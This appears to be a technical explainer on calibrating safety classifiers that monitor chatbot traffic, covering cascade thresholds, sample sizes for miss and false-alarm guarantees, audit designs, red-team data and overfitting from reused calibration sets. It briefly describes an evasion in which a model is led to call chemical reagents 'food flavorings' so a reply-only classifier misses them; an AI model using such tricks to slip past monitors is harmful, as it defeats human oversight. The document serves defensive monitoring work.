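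The range of the loss, H, matters much more here because the loss can reach 1,000 with 1,000 sentences, compared with 20 for the shorter answers. The number of answers needed, n, grows with the square of H, so the larger range alone means the operator would need 2,500 times as many answers to keep the same tolerance in sentences. If the operator measures the share of sentences handled wrongly instead, H stays at 1, but the tolerance is then also a share.

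Counting pieces can also overstate the dimension. *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?* (Balcan, Kingsford and colleagues, 2021) bounds the dimension by how often the loss crosses a target as the parameter varies. Suppose that once an answer turns harmful, every later sentence is harmful too. The loss falls as the alarm moves towards the first harmful sentence and rises after that, so it crosses any target at most twice. The dimension is then at most 2, however long the answers are.

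### Three numbers in a cascade

Let p be the probe's score for an exchange and q the second classifier's. Let a be the escalation threshold, w the weight on the probe and b the final threshold. The cascade flags the exchange if

p > a and wp + (1 − w)q > b

For simplicity, suppose each exchange has only one pair of scores, p and q. For a given exchange, p and q are constants, and each setting of a, w and b is a point in three-dimensional space. The first condition changes at the plane a = p, and the second changes at b = q + w(p − q), which is also a plane because p and q are constant. The decision on this exchange can change only when the setting crosses one of these two planes.

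A set of m exchanges gives 2m planes. In three dimensions, N planes create at most 1 + N + C(N, 2) + C(N, 3) regions, and within each region the decisions on all m exchanges stay the same. For 11 exchanges, N is 22, which gives at most 1 + 22 + 231 + 1,540 = 1,794 regions. Labelling 11 exchanges in every possible way would take 2¹¹ = 2,048 regions, so the VC dimension is at most 10.

Balcan and colleagues prove more generally that with d tuned numbers and k flat boundaries per example, the pseudo-dimension is at most of order d ln(dk), so the bound grows only logarithmically with k. The real cascade scores an exchange repeatedly as the reply grows. With 100 scoring points, each exchange adds 200 planes instead of two, and the same counting argument gives a VC dimension of at most 35.

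If the tuned numbers multiply one another, the boundaries are curved. *Generalization Guarantees on Data-Driven Tuning of Gradient Descent with Langevin Updates* (2026) gives a lemma showing that the pseudo-dimension is then at most of order h log(ΔΛ), where h is the number of tuned numbers, Δ is the highest degree of the formulas involved, and Λ is the number of different comparisons the rule makes.

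The limit of 10 is still far too high for the simple cascade. Suppose the cascade can label m exchanges in every possible way. Whenever it flags the exchange with the lowest probe score, the escalation threshold is below all m probe scores, so only w and b determine how it labels the other m − 1. Each of those m − 1 exchanges contributes one line in the plane of w and b. Three lines create at most seven regions, but labelling three exchanges in every way takes eight, so m − 1 is at most 2. The VC dimension is therefore at most 3, and it is exactly 3 because the cascade can label some sets of three exchanges in all eight ways.

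### What the extra numbers cost

A single threshold required 7.4 million harmless examples under the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, for a tolerance of 0.05 percentage points and 95% confidence. The general theorem has an unspecified constant, so it gives only a rough comparison for the cascade. With δ = 5%, d + ln(1/δ) is about 4 for one threshold, 6 for the cascade's exact dimension of 3, and 13 for the dimension of 10 from the plane count. If the constant were the same in each case, the cascade would need about 11 million examples based on the exact dimension, or 24 million based on the plane count.

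The operator can get a figure without an unknown constant by limiting the choices in advance. Allowing 100 values for each of the three numbers gives a million settings. Hoeffding's inequality, with the failure probability divided among them, then requires

n = ln(2 × 1,000,000/0.05) / (2ε²)

or about 35 million examples. A million times as many settings requires less than five times as many examples, because the number of settings enters only through its logarithm.

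These figures are large mainly because they allow for error rates near 50%, as the figures for one threshold did. To enforce only the 0.1% limit, the operator can apply an exact binomial test to each of the million settings, with a failure probability of 5% divided by a million. A setting with no false alarms then needs 16,803 harmless examples to pass, compared with 2,995 for a single threshold. With 50,000 examples, a setting passes if it produces at most 16 false alarms, whereas the rank rule allows 38.

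This correction is stricter than necessary because neighbouring settings flag almost the same exchanges, so their errors mostly overlap. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) illustrates the effect for a cascade of language models that processes records. Its simplest method uses Hoeffding's inequality and divides the failure probability. In a worked example, this method chose a threshold with 66% recall, although another threshold met the same precision requirement with 83% recall.

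An operator with two labelled sets can avoid needing most of the extra examples. They use the first set to choose the escalation threshold and the weight, then freeze both. Each exchange then has a single final score, which is the lowest possible value if the probe doesn't escalate the exchange. The operator can set the final threshold on the second set with the rank rule, which again needs only 2,995 harmless examples.

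The escalation threshold needs no correction if the operator wants to limit only false positives, because the first stage can prevent a flag but never add one. If the second stage would flag at most 0.1% of harmless exchanges when scoring all of them, the cascade also flags at most 0.1% of them at any escalation threshold, even one chosen after looking at the data.

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of an earlier two-stage version one at a time. They first calibrated the second classifier on its own to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, then set the first classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage, and the system refused 0.036% of production traffic. But when they compared mixing weights for other pairs of classifiers, they used the test set to pick the best weight, so the measured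 results are too favourable.

The miss rate depends on the escalation threshold, because any harmful exchange the probe fails to escalate gets through. The operator therefore has to measure misses on the whole cascade.

### Separate thresholds for languages and types of harm

A classifier may score harmless messages higher in one language than in another, and with a single threshold, the overall false-positive rate can hide the difference. If a language makes up 1% of harmless traffic and has a false-positive rate of 5%, it adds only 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate. The system could still meet the 0.1% limit overall while users of that language faced a false-positive rate fifty times the limit.

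Giving each of K languages its own threshold raises the VC dimension only to K. For ten languages, the general theorem then suggests about three times as many examples as for one threshold. But a sample of that size controls only the overall false-positive rate. To limit the rate within each language, the operator has to treat each language as a separate calibration problem.

If an operator wants 95% confidence that all of ten languages meet the 0.1% limit, each language gets a failure probability of 0.5%. The rank rule then needs at least 5,296 harmless examples per language, or 52,960 in total. A random sample would need about 530,000 exchanges to include enough examples of a language that makes up 1% of traffic, so sampling each language separately is better. If a language has too few exchanges even then, the operator can group it with others, but the guarantee covers only the group's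 combined rate.

*A note on conditional PAC-efficient reasoning in large language model routing* (2025) addresses a related problem, choosing thresholds that route queries between language models. Its guarantees also apply to each group of queries separately, and they too depend on having enough calibration examples in each group.

A classifier can give one exchange a separate score for each type of harm. Suppose a system has ten scores and flags an exchange if any of them exceeds its threshold. Developers can use the same harmless examples to calibrate all ten thresholds, but the false positives add up. If each threshold flags a different 0.1% of harmless exchanges, the system flags 1% of them.

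The operator can keep the total within 0.1% by limiting each type to 0.01%. With the failure probability divided by ten as before, this requires at least 52,981 harmless examples, which all ten types share. Harmful examples are harder to share, since testing on fraud reveals little about how well the system detects instructions for making weapons. To show with 95% confidence that all ten miss rates are at most 5%, the operator needs at least 104 harmful examples of each type, and the system must catch every one.

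### Why the scores must come from other data

All these counts treat the scores as fixed. In the cascade, p and q determine where an exchange's planes lie, and only a, w and b can vary. If the developer trained the probe on the calibration examples, the count would have to include the probe's weights too.

Tuning all the weights of a large probe would make the bound useless. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would have about 188,000 weights. A linear rule with that many weights and an adjustable threshold has a VC dimension one higher than the number of weights, so the general theorem would require about 47,000 times as many examples as for a single threshold. This is a worst-case figure. Trained probes often generalise from far fewer examples, but the piece-counting argument would no longer guarantee that they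 do.

The method also extends to settings that change the trained model itself, but the unit of data changes too. *Provably tuning the ElasticNet across instances* (Balcan, Khodak and colleagues, 2022) studies a type of regression with two adjustable penalties. Each "example" in its theorem is an entire dataset, with its own training and validation parts. For p input features, up to p·3ᵖ curves divide the space of penalties, which is about 590,000 curves when p is ten. The pseudo-dimension is still at most of order p², because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of curves.

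Neural networks are harder to analyse because a small change in a training setting can produce completely different weights. *Sample complexity of data-driven tuning of model hyperparameters in neural networks* (Balcan, Nguyen and Sharma, 2025) derives bounds for one such setting by counting the jumps and local maxima in the network's best achievable performance as the setting varies. Its theorem also requires a sample of many datasets. A company retraining one safety classifier usually has a single dataset, so neither result gives the number of labelled exchanges the company needs.

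## Getting enough labelled harmful examples

In the running example, checking the 5% miss limit takes far more labelling than checking the 0.1% false-positive limit, even though the miss limit is fifty times looser. The rank rule's 2,995 harmless examples are easy to collect. But if one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to label about 590,000 random exchanges to find the minimum of 59 harmful ones. At 30 seconds each, that would take about 4,900 hours.

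Even then, the classifier would have to catch all 59 to pass. A classifier with a true miss rate of 2%, well within the limit, would do so only 30% of the time. To give it a 90% chance of passing, the operator needs 311 harmful examples and can allow up to nine misses. Finding that many in random traffic takes about 3.1 million labels, or three days of the chatbot's entire traffic.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* reports a standard error of 3 to 7 percentage points for recall measured on blocks of 300 labels. That is too imprecise to reliably tell a miss rate of 5% from one of 10%.

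### When reviewers make mistakes

A reviewer who wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless exchanges as harmful adds about 1,000 false "harmful" labels to the 100 true ones in a day's traffic. If the classifier catches 95 of the 100 truly harmful exchanges and lets through nearly all the mislabelled ones, its measured miss rate will be about 91% instead of 5%. The measured miss rate can also be too low if the reviewer overlooks the same disguised requests as the classifier, and collecting more labels from that reviewer won't expose the error.

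*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. Pinterest has a language model label a sample of content every day to estimate how often users see material that breaks its rules. When the prevalence is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means that about half of all "violating" labels are wrong. Pinterest therefore tunes the model's instructions mainly to avoid false positives.

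In principle, the operator can correct for known error rates. If the true prevalence is θ, and a labeller recognises a share r of harmful inputs and mislabels a share f of harmless ones, the measured prevalence is rθ + f(1 − θ). Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

With r = 90% and f = 0.1%, the running example has a measured prevalence of 0.109%, and the formula recovers the true prevalence of 0.01%. But if the operator estimates f as 0.11%, the formula gives a negative prevalence. Measuring f to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 380,000 exchanges already known to be harmless.

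Having a second reviewer reread only the exchanges labelled harmful takes less work. For a full day's traffic, that means about 1,100 extra readings, and if the second reviewer errs independently at the same rate, only about one false label remains. That independence is doubtful, though, because Dobi and colleagues found that most of their labeller's false positives were borderline material, where two reviewers may well make the same mistake. In that case, clarifying the policy may help more than adding a reviewer.

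### Auditing the traffic that passed

Reviewers already see the flagged exchanges, so the operator knows how many harmful ones the classifier caught. Reviewers can estimate how many it missed by labelling a random sample of the unflagged exchanges.

Suppose the classifier caught 80 harmful exchanges in a day, and 3,000 random unflagged exchanges all turn out to be harmless. The operator can then be 95% confident only that at most about 0.1% of unflagged exchanges are harmful. There are about 999,000 unflagged exchanges, so the classifier could have missed up to about 1,000 harmful ones. The operator can therefore certify only that recall is above roughly 7% (80/1,080).

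Certifying a recall of 80% requires showing that the classifier missed at most 20 harmful exchanges, which takes about 150,000 labels with no harmful exchanges among them. Even if the classifier had missed only five, a sample that large would contain at least one of them about half the time. Certifying the running example's 95% recall would take about 710,000 clean labels. Spreading the audit over several days doesn't reduce these numbers, because the maximum allowed rate of misses stays the same.

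Lawyers face a similar problem when they use classifiers to find relevant documents for a court case. They call the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant "elusion". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion with 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error. In the running example, a 2% margin on the unflagged traffic is about 20,000 exchanges, 200 times the number of harmful exchanges in a day. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors for implying that such margins also apply to recall.

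Repeating an audit until it passes weakens it further. Some legal teams stop reviewing once a random sample of the unreviewed documents contains nothing relevant. Otherwise, they retrain the classifier and try again. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) points out that this procedure tends to stop on a lucky sample. If 0.1% of unflagged exchanges are harmful, an audit of 3,000 has a 5% chance of including no harmful ones. If the classifier doesn't improve over ten attempts, the chance of at least one such audit is 40%. An operator who plans several attempts can divide the allowed failure probability among them.

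### Sampling more heavily where scores are high

In a random audit, most of the labelled exchanges have very low scores. The operator can instead sample high-scoring unflagged exchanges more heavily and weight each label by the inverse of its selection probability. An exchange that had a 1 in 100 chance of selection then counts as 100 exchanges. As long as every exchange has some chance of selection, the estimated number of misses is right on average, even if the scores predict harm poorly.

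Suppose the classifier missed 20 harmful exchanges, 18 of them among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged exchanges. Reviewers label all 10,000, plus 10,000 drawn at random from the other 989,000 unflagged exchanges. Each randomly drawn exchange counts as 98.9 exchanges in the estimated number of misses, which has a standard deviation of 14. If reviewers instead labelled 20,000 exchanges drawn at random from all the unflagged traffic, the standard deviation would be 31, and they would need about 93,000 labels to reduce it to 14.

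These savings disappear when misses have low scores. If ten of the 20 had scored low, both designs would have a standard deviation of 31. If all 20 had, the score-based design would be worse, at 44.

Sampling by score also does little to help guarantee recall. If reviewers find the 18 high-scoring misses and nothing harmful among 10,000 low-scoring exchanges, up to 296 low-scoring misses could still remain, so the operator can certify a recall of only 20%. A random sample of 20,000 with no misses would certify 35%. To do better with score-based sampling, the operator has to assume that low-scoring exchanges are almost never harmful, which is what the audit was meant to check.

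Attackers can deliberately make harmful examples score low. Cunningham and colleagues found that people could get a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so that a classifier reading only the reply could miss the harmful content. A classifier that also reads the request is more likely to detect it, so its score may be better for choosing which examples to sample than the score of the classifier being tested.

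Dobi and colleagues use score-based sampling in production. They select each item with a probability that depends on its views and risk score, and add a small constant to the score so that no item's probability falls to zero. In three policy areas, this raised the share of violating items in the sample 6- to 11-fold compared with sampling by views alone.

They also tested how far to push the method, using simulated data with 10,000 labels. Sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Sampling in proportion to its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because the weights became too uneven. To monitor this, the team calculates the effective sample size, the number of independent, equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. For weights a, Kish's approximation is

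effective sample size = (Σa)² / Σa²

With the fourth power, the effective sample size fell to about 1% of the actual number of labels. But it doesn't reflect every problem. When the researchers made the scores less informative, it barely changed while the interval widened by up to 63%, so they also track how many violating items the sample contains.

In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divide the data into bands, give each band labels in proportion to its size, and favour likely errors when sampling within each band. On images of handwritten digits, where the classifier erred about 1% of the time, their estimate with 100 labels had about a ninth of the mean squared error of random sampling. On breast cancer data, favouring likely errors without bands did slightly worse than random sampling, probably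 because the scores matched the errors poorly. Adding bands made it 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling.

They also prove that a severe mismatch between scores and errors can remove the advantage. The lowest error rate in their experiments was 0.44%, so the results are little evidence about harms as rare as 0.01%.

The minimum of 59 also doesn't apply to weighted examples, because it holds only if every harmful example had the same chance of being selected. The operator needs a confidence bound that accounts for the weights. The operator knows these weights, but would have to estimate them when reweighting calibration data to match different traffic.

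### Red-team and synthetic examples

A developer can have people or language models produce harmful examples instead of searching traffic for them. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers who were trying to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the running example, finding 7,000 harmful exchanges by random sampling would take 70 million labels.

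Red-teaming isn't cheap either. The company offered maximum bounties of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign, and participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. Synthetic examples cost much less, and Cunningham and colleagues used them to train their classifiers. But they warn that relying only on synthetic tests can lead developers to overfit to a limited set of cases, so they also recommend regular human red-teaming.

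Both kinds of example come from a different distribution than harmful traffic. Paid red-teamers look for ways around a classifier, while many ordinary users may ask for harmful help directly, so the miss rate may be higher on red-team examples than in traffic. It may also be lower, if real attackers use methods the red-teamers didn't try. A 95% guarantee calibrated on red-team data applies to future attacks drawn in the same way, and extending it to traffic requires a separate argument.

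Red-team examples also come in clusters, because one person may submit hundreds of variations on the same strategy. In the campaigns that Cunningham and colleagues describe, participants tried to get answers to eight set questions, and the bounties favoured strategies that worked on many of them. If a classifier misses one example of a strategy, it will probably miss other examples of the same strategy.

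Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of examples per cluster, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two examples from the same cluster. The examples are as informative as independent ones if ρ is 0, and each cluster counts as one example if ρ is 1. The effective sample size is the number of examples divided by the design effect.

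Suppose 7,000 exchanges come from 70 attackers, with 100 exchanges each and ρ = 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the 7,000 exchanges are equivalent to about 230 independent ones. If the measured attack success rate were 1.4%, its 95% margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points for 7,000 independent exchanges.

Collecting more exchanges from the same attackers hardly increases the effective sample size. With 1,000 exchanges from each of the 70 attackers, it would rise only from 228 to 233. If 700 attackers contributed ten exchanges each, the total would still be 7,000, but the effective sample size would be about 1,900. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore recruit more attackers and seek more varied methods before asking each person for more attempts.

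Clusters also affect how the developer splits the data. If exchanges from the same attacker appear in both the training and calibration data, the classifier may recognise that person's habits, which would make the measured miss rate too low. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by testing only on exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used for training. Attackers can still copy methods from one another, so separating the data by method as well would be a stricter test.

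### Published miss rates

Public benchmarks offer ready-made harmful examples, but their results vary too much to replace an operator's own measurements. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested four safety classifiers on the same items, about half of them harmful, from six public benchmarks.

| Classifier | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Aegis 7B | 16.7% | 18.7% |
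| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34.5% | 4.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2% | 3.8% |

Part of the difference comes from where each classifier sets its threshold, since the two with the lowest miss rates also raise the most false alarms. Differences in policy also contribute. ShieldGemma covers only four types of harm, so it misses most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a benchmark that defines harm much more broadly. WildGuard and Aegis also have an advantage because their training data overlaps with the benchmarks that share their names.

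A single model's results can vary just as widely across benchmarks. OLMo-2-7B, a general-purpose language model that Hu also tested, missed 16% of harmful items on one benchmark and 94% on another. Each benchmark has only about 100 harmful items, so chance adds uncertainty. If a classifier misses 10 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 5% to 18%.

Some of the benchmark labels are also open to dispute. Hu had two language models relabel 25 items from each of six benchmarks. On the Aegis items, the models' agreement with the benchmark's labels was 0.68 and 0.61, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their agreement with each other was 0.91. With only 25 items this is weak evidence, but it suggests that some apparent misses may reflect disagreements over policy.

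### Labels that exist only for reviewed inputs

In many systems, reviewers see only the exchanges the classifier flags. Every known harmful example then scores above the threshold, so the measured miss rate is zero whatever the true rate. The operator can calculate how many of the harmful exchanges already caught would be missed at a higher threshold, but not how many more a lower threshold would catch.

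User reports don't supply enough labelled harmful examples. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between reports and the prevalence of violating content, and note that some users don't report material they were looking for. Someone who asks a chatbot for harmful help has little reason to report the answer.

The operator can get unbiased evidence by sending a random share of unflagged exchanges to reviewers. Reviewing one in 1,000 would add about 1,000 labels a day and roughly double the reviewers' work. Collecting the 150,000 clean labels needed to certify a recall of 80% would take about five months at that pace.

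Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, study how to choose which labels to buy while making decisions. In their setting, patients arrive one at a time, and a hospital either pays for a test that reveals whether the patient is ill or predicts the result from the patient's features. The hospital never learns whether its predictions for untested patients were right. It aims to use as few tests as possible while keeping the share of wrong answers at or below α.

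Their algorithm, SCOUT, assumes a logistic model, in which a weighted sum of a patient's features determines the probability of illness. It tests patients whose estimated sum is close to zero, where illness and health are about equally likely, and predicts whether the rest are ill. It estimates the weights from the test results, and it uses the features of arriving patients to estimate how common each kind of patient is. At first it tests a wide range of patients to allow for errors in these estimates, and it narrows the range as the estimates improve.

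SCOUT guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the share of wrong answers stays within α at every point up to the last of T patients. It needs more tests than a hospital that already knows the model and the patient population, but the number of extra tests grows roughly as √T, so the number per patient shrinks over time. In simulations with α set to 5% and 10%, the error rate approached the limit but did not exceed it.

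The proof assumes that patients are independent draws from one distribution whose density has upper and lower bounds, so no region of possible features is empty or extremely crowded. It also assumes that the logistic model holds for all patients, because SCOUT uses the results from uncertain cases to infer the risk in cases it never tests. For a safety classifier, this would mean assuming that we could use labels on borderline exchanges to estimate how often low-scoring exchanges are harmful. Disguised attacks could easily make that assumption false.

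The model's scaling also rules out rare harms. Baharav and colleagues limit both the features and the weights to length 1, so the probability of illness always lies between about 27% and 73%, whereas the average probability of harm in the running example is 0.01%. With α at 5%, even a hospital that knew the model would have to test at least 81% of patients on average.

Finally, the guarantee limits the total error rate instead of the miss rate. In the running example, a classifier that never flags anything has a total error rate of 0.01%, although it misses every harmful exchange. Baharav and colleagues suggest handling the two kinds of error separately as a simple extension, but leave it to future work.

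## Reusing a calibration set after changing the classifier

Harmful examples are expensive to collect, so an operator will want to keep using the same ones as the classifier changes. Whether this is safe depends on what changes. If the scores stay the same and only the threshold moves, a uniform bound covers every threshold, so the operator can move the threshold repeatedly without further correction. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) makes the general point that if the sample is large enough for every rule in a limited family, the analyst can choose rules before or after seeing earlier results. The operator can also retune the cascade's three numbers if the bound covers all their settings. The rank rule's guarantee, however, fails if the operator later lowers the threshold to catch more harmful exchanges.

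### How a new version breaks the guarantee

Suppose the classifier is a language model that follows a written policy, and it misses four of 59 harmful calibration examples. The developer reads the four, adds a sentence about each to the policy, and scores the same 59 again. The classifier now catches them all, but this is weak evidence about future traffic, because the developer wrote the new sentences to catch those four examples. The evidence is weak for the same reason if the developer retrains the classifier on the missed examples or chooses features because they separate the calibration examples well.

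The bound for thresholds no longer applies, because it assumes that the scores don't depend on the calibration labels. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that a model built with knowledge of earlier test results is not independent of the test data, so the usual guarantee fails.

This can happen even if the developer never reads the errors. Suppose the true miss rate is 8%, above the 5% limit, and the developer tries many changes to the policy that alter which harmful exchanges the classifier misses but leave the true miss rate at 8%. The table shows how often at least one version passes the tests described earlier, which require catching all of 59 harmful examples or missing at most nine of 311.

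| Versions tried | Chance that one passes with 59 examples | Chance that one passes with 311 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| 20 | 14% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 52% | 1.5% |

These figures are for versions that each miss a new random selection of exchanges. Real versions share many of their errors, so the true chances would be lower.

Combining changes that seemed to help inflates measured accuracy more than picking the best one. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), using 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes unrelated to its label. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard deviation of chance variation, and combined up to 500 of them into a classifier. Its measured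 accuracy on the test set was over 63%, although no classifier could truly do better than 50%.

The 63% accuracy comes from the roughly 500 of the 10,000 attributes that pass both checks by luck. On the test set, each appears to point towards the right label by about 1.5/√n standard deviations, where n is the number of test examples. Adding up k attributes multiplies this apparent signal by k but the random scatter only by √k, so the combined advantage is about 1.5√(k/n). With k = 500 and n = 10,000, that is about a third of a standard deviation, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 63%.

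### What k rounds cost

With k questions and n samples, the analyst's false advantage grows as √(k/n), so keeping it below a tolerance α requires a sample size proportional to k/α². *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) gives this rate for an analyst who sees exact measured averages and uses them to choose later questions. If the analyst fixes all k questions in advance, the sample size only needs to grow as log(k)/α².

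For the 5% miss limit, we can calculate exactly how many samples several remedies require. The operator wants 95% confidence that no version with a miss rate above 5% passes in any of k rounds. A version passes only if it catches every harmful example in the set.

| Remedy | 1 version | 20 versions | 100 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New harmful examples for each version | 59 | 2,340 | 14,900 |
| One set, all versions fixed in advance | 59 | 117 | 149 |
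| One set, developer learns only "pass" or "fail" | 59 | 329 | 1,410 |

The first two rows divide the 5% failure probability by the number of versions. With 20 versions, each test then needs 117 examples. Collecting new examples for each version takes 2,340 in total, while versions fixed in advance can all share one set of 117. But a developer who fixes all 20 versions in advance can't use the first version's test results when writing the second.

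The third row comes from *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019), which describes a system that automatically tests each new version of a model. If developers learn only whether each version passed, there are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of pass/fail results after k versions. Each sequence leads to one next version, so the operator can treat all possible versions as a list fixed in advance and divide the failure probability by 2ᵏ. The number of harmful examples needed still grows in proportion to k, but each extra version adds only about 14.

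This works only if developers learn nothing else. If they also see the measured miss rate, or which examples the classifier missed, many more histories are possible.

### Adding noise to the answers

Developers often need more than "pass" or "fail". The operator can give them numerical results with random noise added, using a technique called differential privacy. The operator adds enough noise that changing any one example barely alters the probability of any result. Developers then learn little about individual examples, so they can't easily fit the next version of the classifier to them.

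Dwork and colleagues (2014) used this idea to answer k adaptive questions with a sample that grows roughly as √k/α^2.5. Bassily and colleagues improved this to about √k/α², ignoring logarithmic factors. The 2014 paper also shows that if the k questions are asked in r rounds, and answers influence only the questions in later rounds, a sample proportional to r·log(k)/α² is enough. A developer can therefore save data by testing versions in batches, which reduces r.

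Dwork and colleagues introduced the reusable holdout in 2015. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a version's average result on the training data with its average result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training result, so the developer learns only that the version hasn't overfitted much. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised cutoff, it returns the held-out result with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops returning results when the budget runs out.

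In the simulation with random attributes, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result using the same 10,000 held-out examples, but with less noise than the proof requires. Under the theorem's constants, an operator who wants answers to 100 questions within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten overfitted versions, would need about 55 million held-out examples. Collecting a new set for every question would take about 166,000 in total. The proven guarantee therefore saves data only when there are a great many questions and few of them overfit. Dwork and colleagues say the theorem's values are not meant for direct use.

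### Limits on any remedy

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no computationally efficient method can use n examples to accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered that limit to about n². Adding noise to the answers nearly reaches this limit, since answering k questions this way takes a sample proportional to √k, so n examples can answer about n² questions.

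In both proofs, an analyst who knows the true distribution tries to make the method fail. The analyst uses the answers to work out, one by one, which examples are in the sample, then asks a question on which those examples are unrepresentative. Both proofs assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption. The proofs also require the data to have enough dimensions that the number of possible inputs grows faster than any fixed power of n. With about n² dimensions, Steinke and Ullman's limit holds even for methods with unlimited computing power.

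When there are fewer possible inputs, slow methods can use much smaller samples, whose size grows only with log k. *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (Lyu and Talwar, 2024) showed that the best known method of this kind is nearly optimal among methods whose answers must also be accurate for the sample itself. Without that requirement, a gap of about 1/α remains between the sample size the best known method needs and the proven minimum.

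These results rule out unlimited reuse, but they don't predict how much an ordinary development team will overfit. A team might try only a few dozen versions, and it doesn't know the true distribution. But an automated search over policy wordings could query the calibration set thousands of times. With 59 harmful examples, n² is only about 3,500, which such a search could reach. This comparison is rough because the theorem doesn't specify its constants.

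### Why reuse often does little harm

Evidence from machine-learning competitions is more reassuring than the theory. Kaggle, which runs such competitions, lets contestants test many models on one set and ranks their final entries on another. In 2014, Dwork and colleagues cited individual Kaggle competitions as clear evidence of overfitting to the reused set. But *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a later study of a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar result for ImageNet, a widely reused collection of labelled photographs, where models ranked in much the same order on new photographs as on the old test set.

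The evidence on automated tuning is more mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined searches over training settings and found that the search itself caused some overfitting in about 40% of runs.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) proposes one explanation, which is that similar models overfit a reused test set less. A thousand models that make nearly the same errors are far less likely to include one that scores well by chance than a thousand unrelated models. Versions of one safety classifier are probably similar too, which should help. But *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* cites theoretical work showing that overfitting to a reused test set is harder when there are many possible labels. Overfitting may therefore be easier with a safety classifier, which usually has two labels, than with ImageNet, which has 1,000.

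Sample size is a bigger difference between calibration sets and machine-learning test sets. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* notes that the test sets typically have at least 10,000 examples. Accuracy measured on 10,000 or more examples has a standard deviation of at most 0.5 percentage points. A miss rate of 5% measured on 59 harmful examples has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a developer has much more random variation to exploit.

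A large harmless set can have the same weakness when the false-positive limit is very low. With 10,000 harmless examples and a 0.1% limit, the rank rule allows only four false alarms. A developer who writes exceptions for a few high-scoring messages can lower the selected threshold, even if the exceptions match almost no other traffic. The ImageNet result doesn't address this problem, because models can keep their ranking while all their error rates rise. An operator with a fixed limit needs to know the actual rate.

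### A weight chosen on the test set

Cunningham and colleagues chose their mixing weights on their test set, which is a mild case of reuse. The attack success rates they reported are probably only slightly too low, because they tuned only one number for each pair of classifiers. If they had considered 101 weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality would require a margin about 1.5 times as wide as for a single weight. Even this overstates the effect, since neighbouring weights give nearly the same decisions. For the best pair, the probe and the small external classifier, equal weights performed almost as well as the chosen ones, so tuning hardly affected that result. Rewriting the training data after reading the successful attacks would have been a much more serious form of reuse.

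Cunningham and colleagues also tested the final production system with new red-teaming. In about 198,000 attempts, participants found one high-risk vulnerability, which they define as an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of the eight target questions in enough detail. Tuning the weight on old attacks could not have biased that test. To remove the bias from the earlier comparison, they could have chosen the weights on exchanges from half of the red-teamers and reported results on the other half.

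### When to retire a calibration set

Setting the threshold by rank on a sample of 50,000 takes only about 44 labels, so the operator can replace the harmless examples with every new version of the classifier and reuse only the harmful set.

For the harmful set, the operator should decide in advance how many versions it may test and tell developers only whether each one passed. They should retire the set as soon as one of three things happens:

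- A version passes.
- The planned number of versions have failed.
- A developer sees a score or an error for any individual example.

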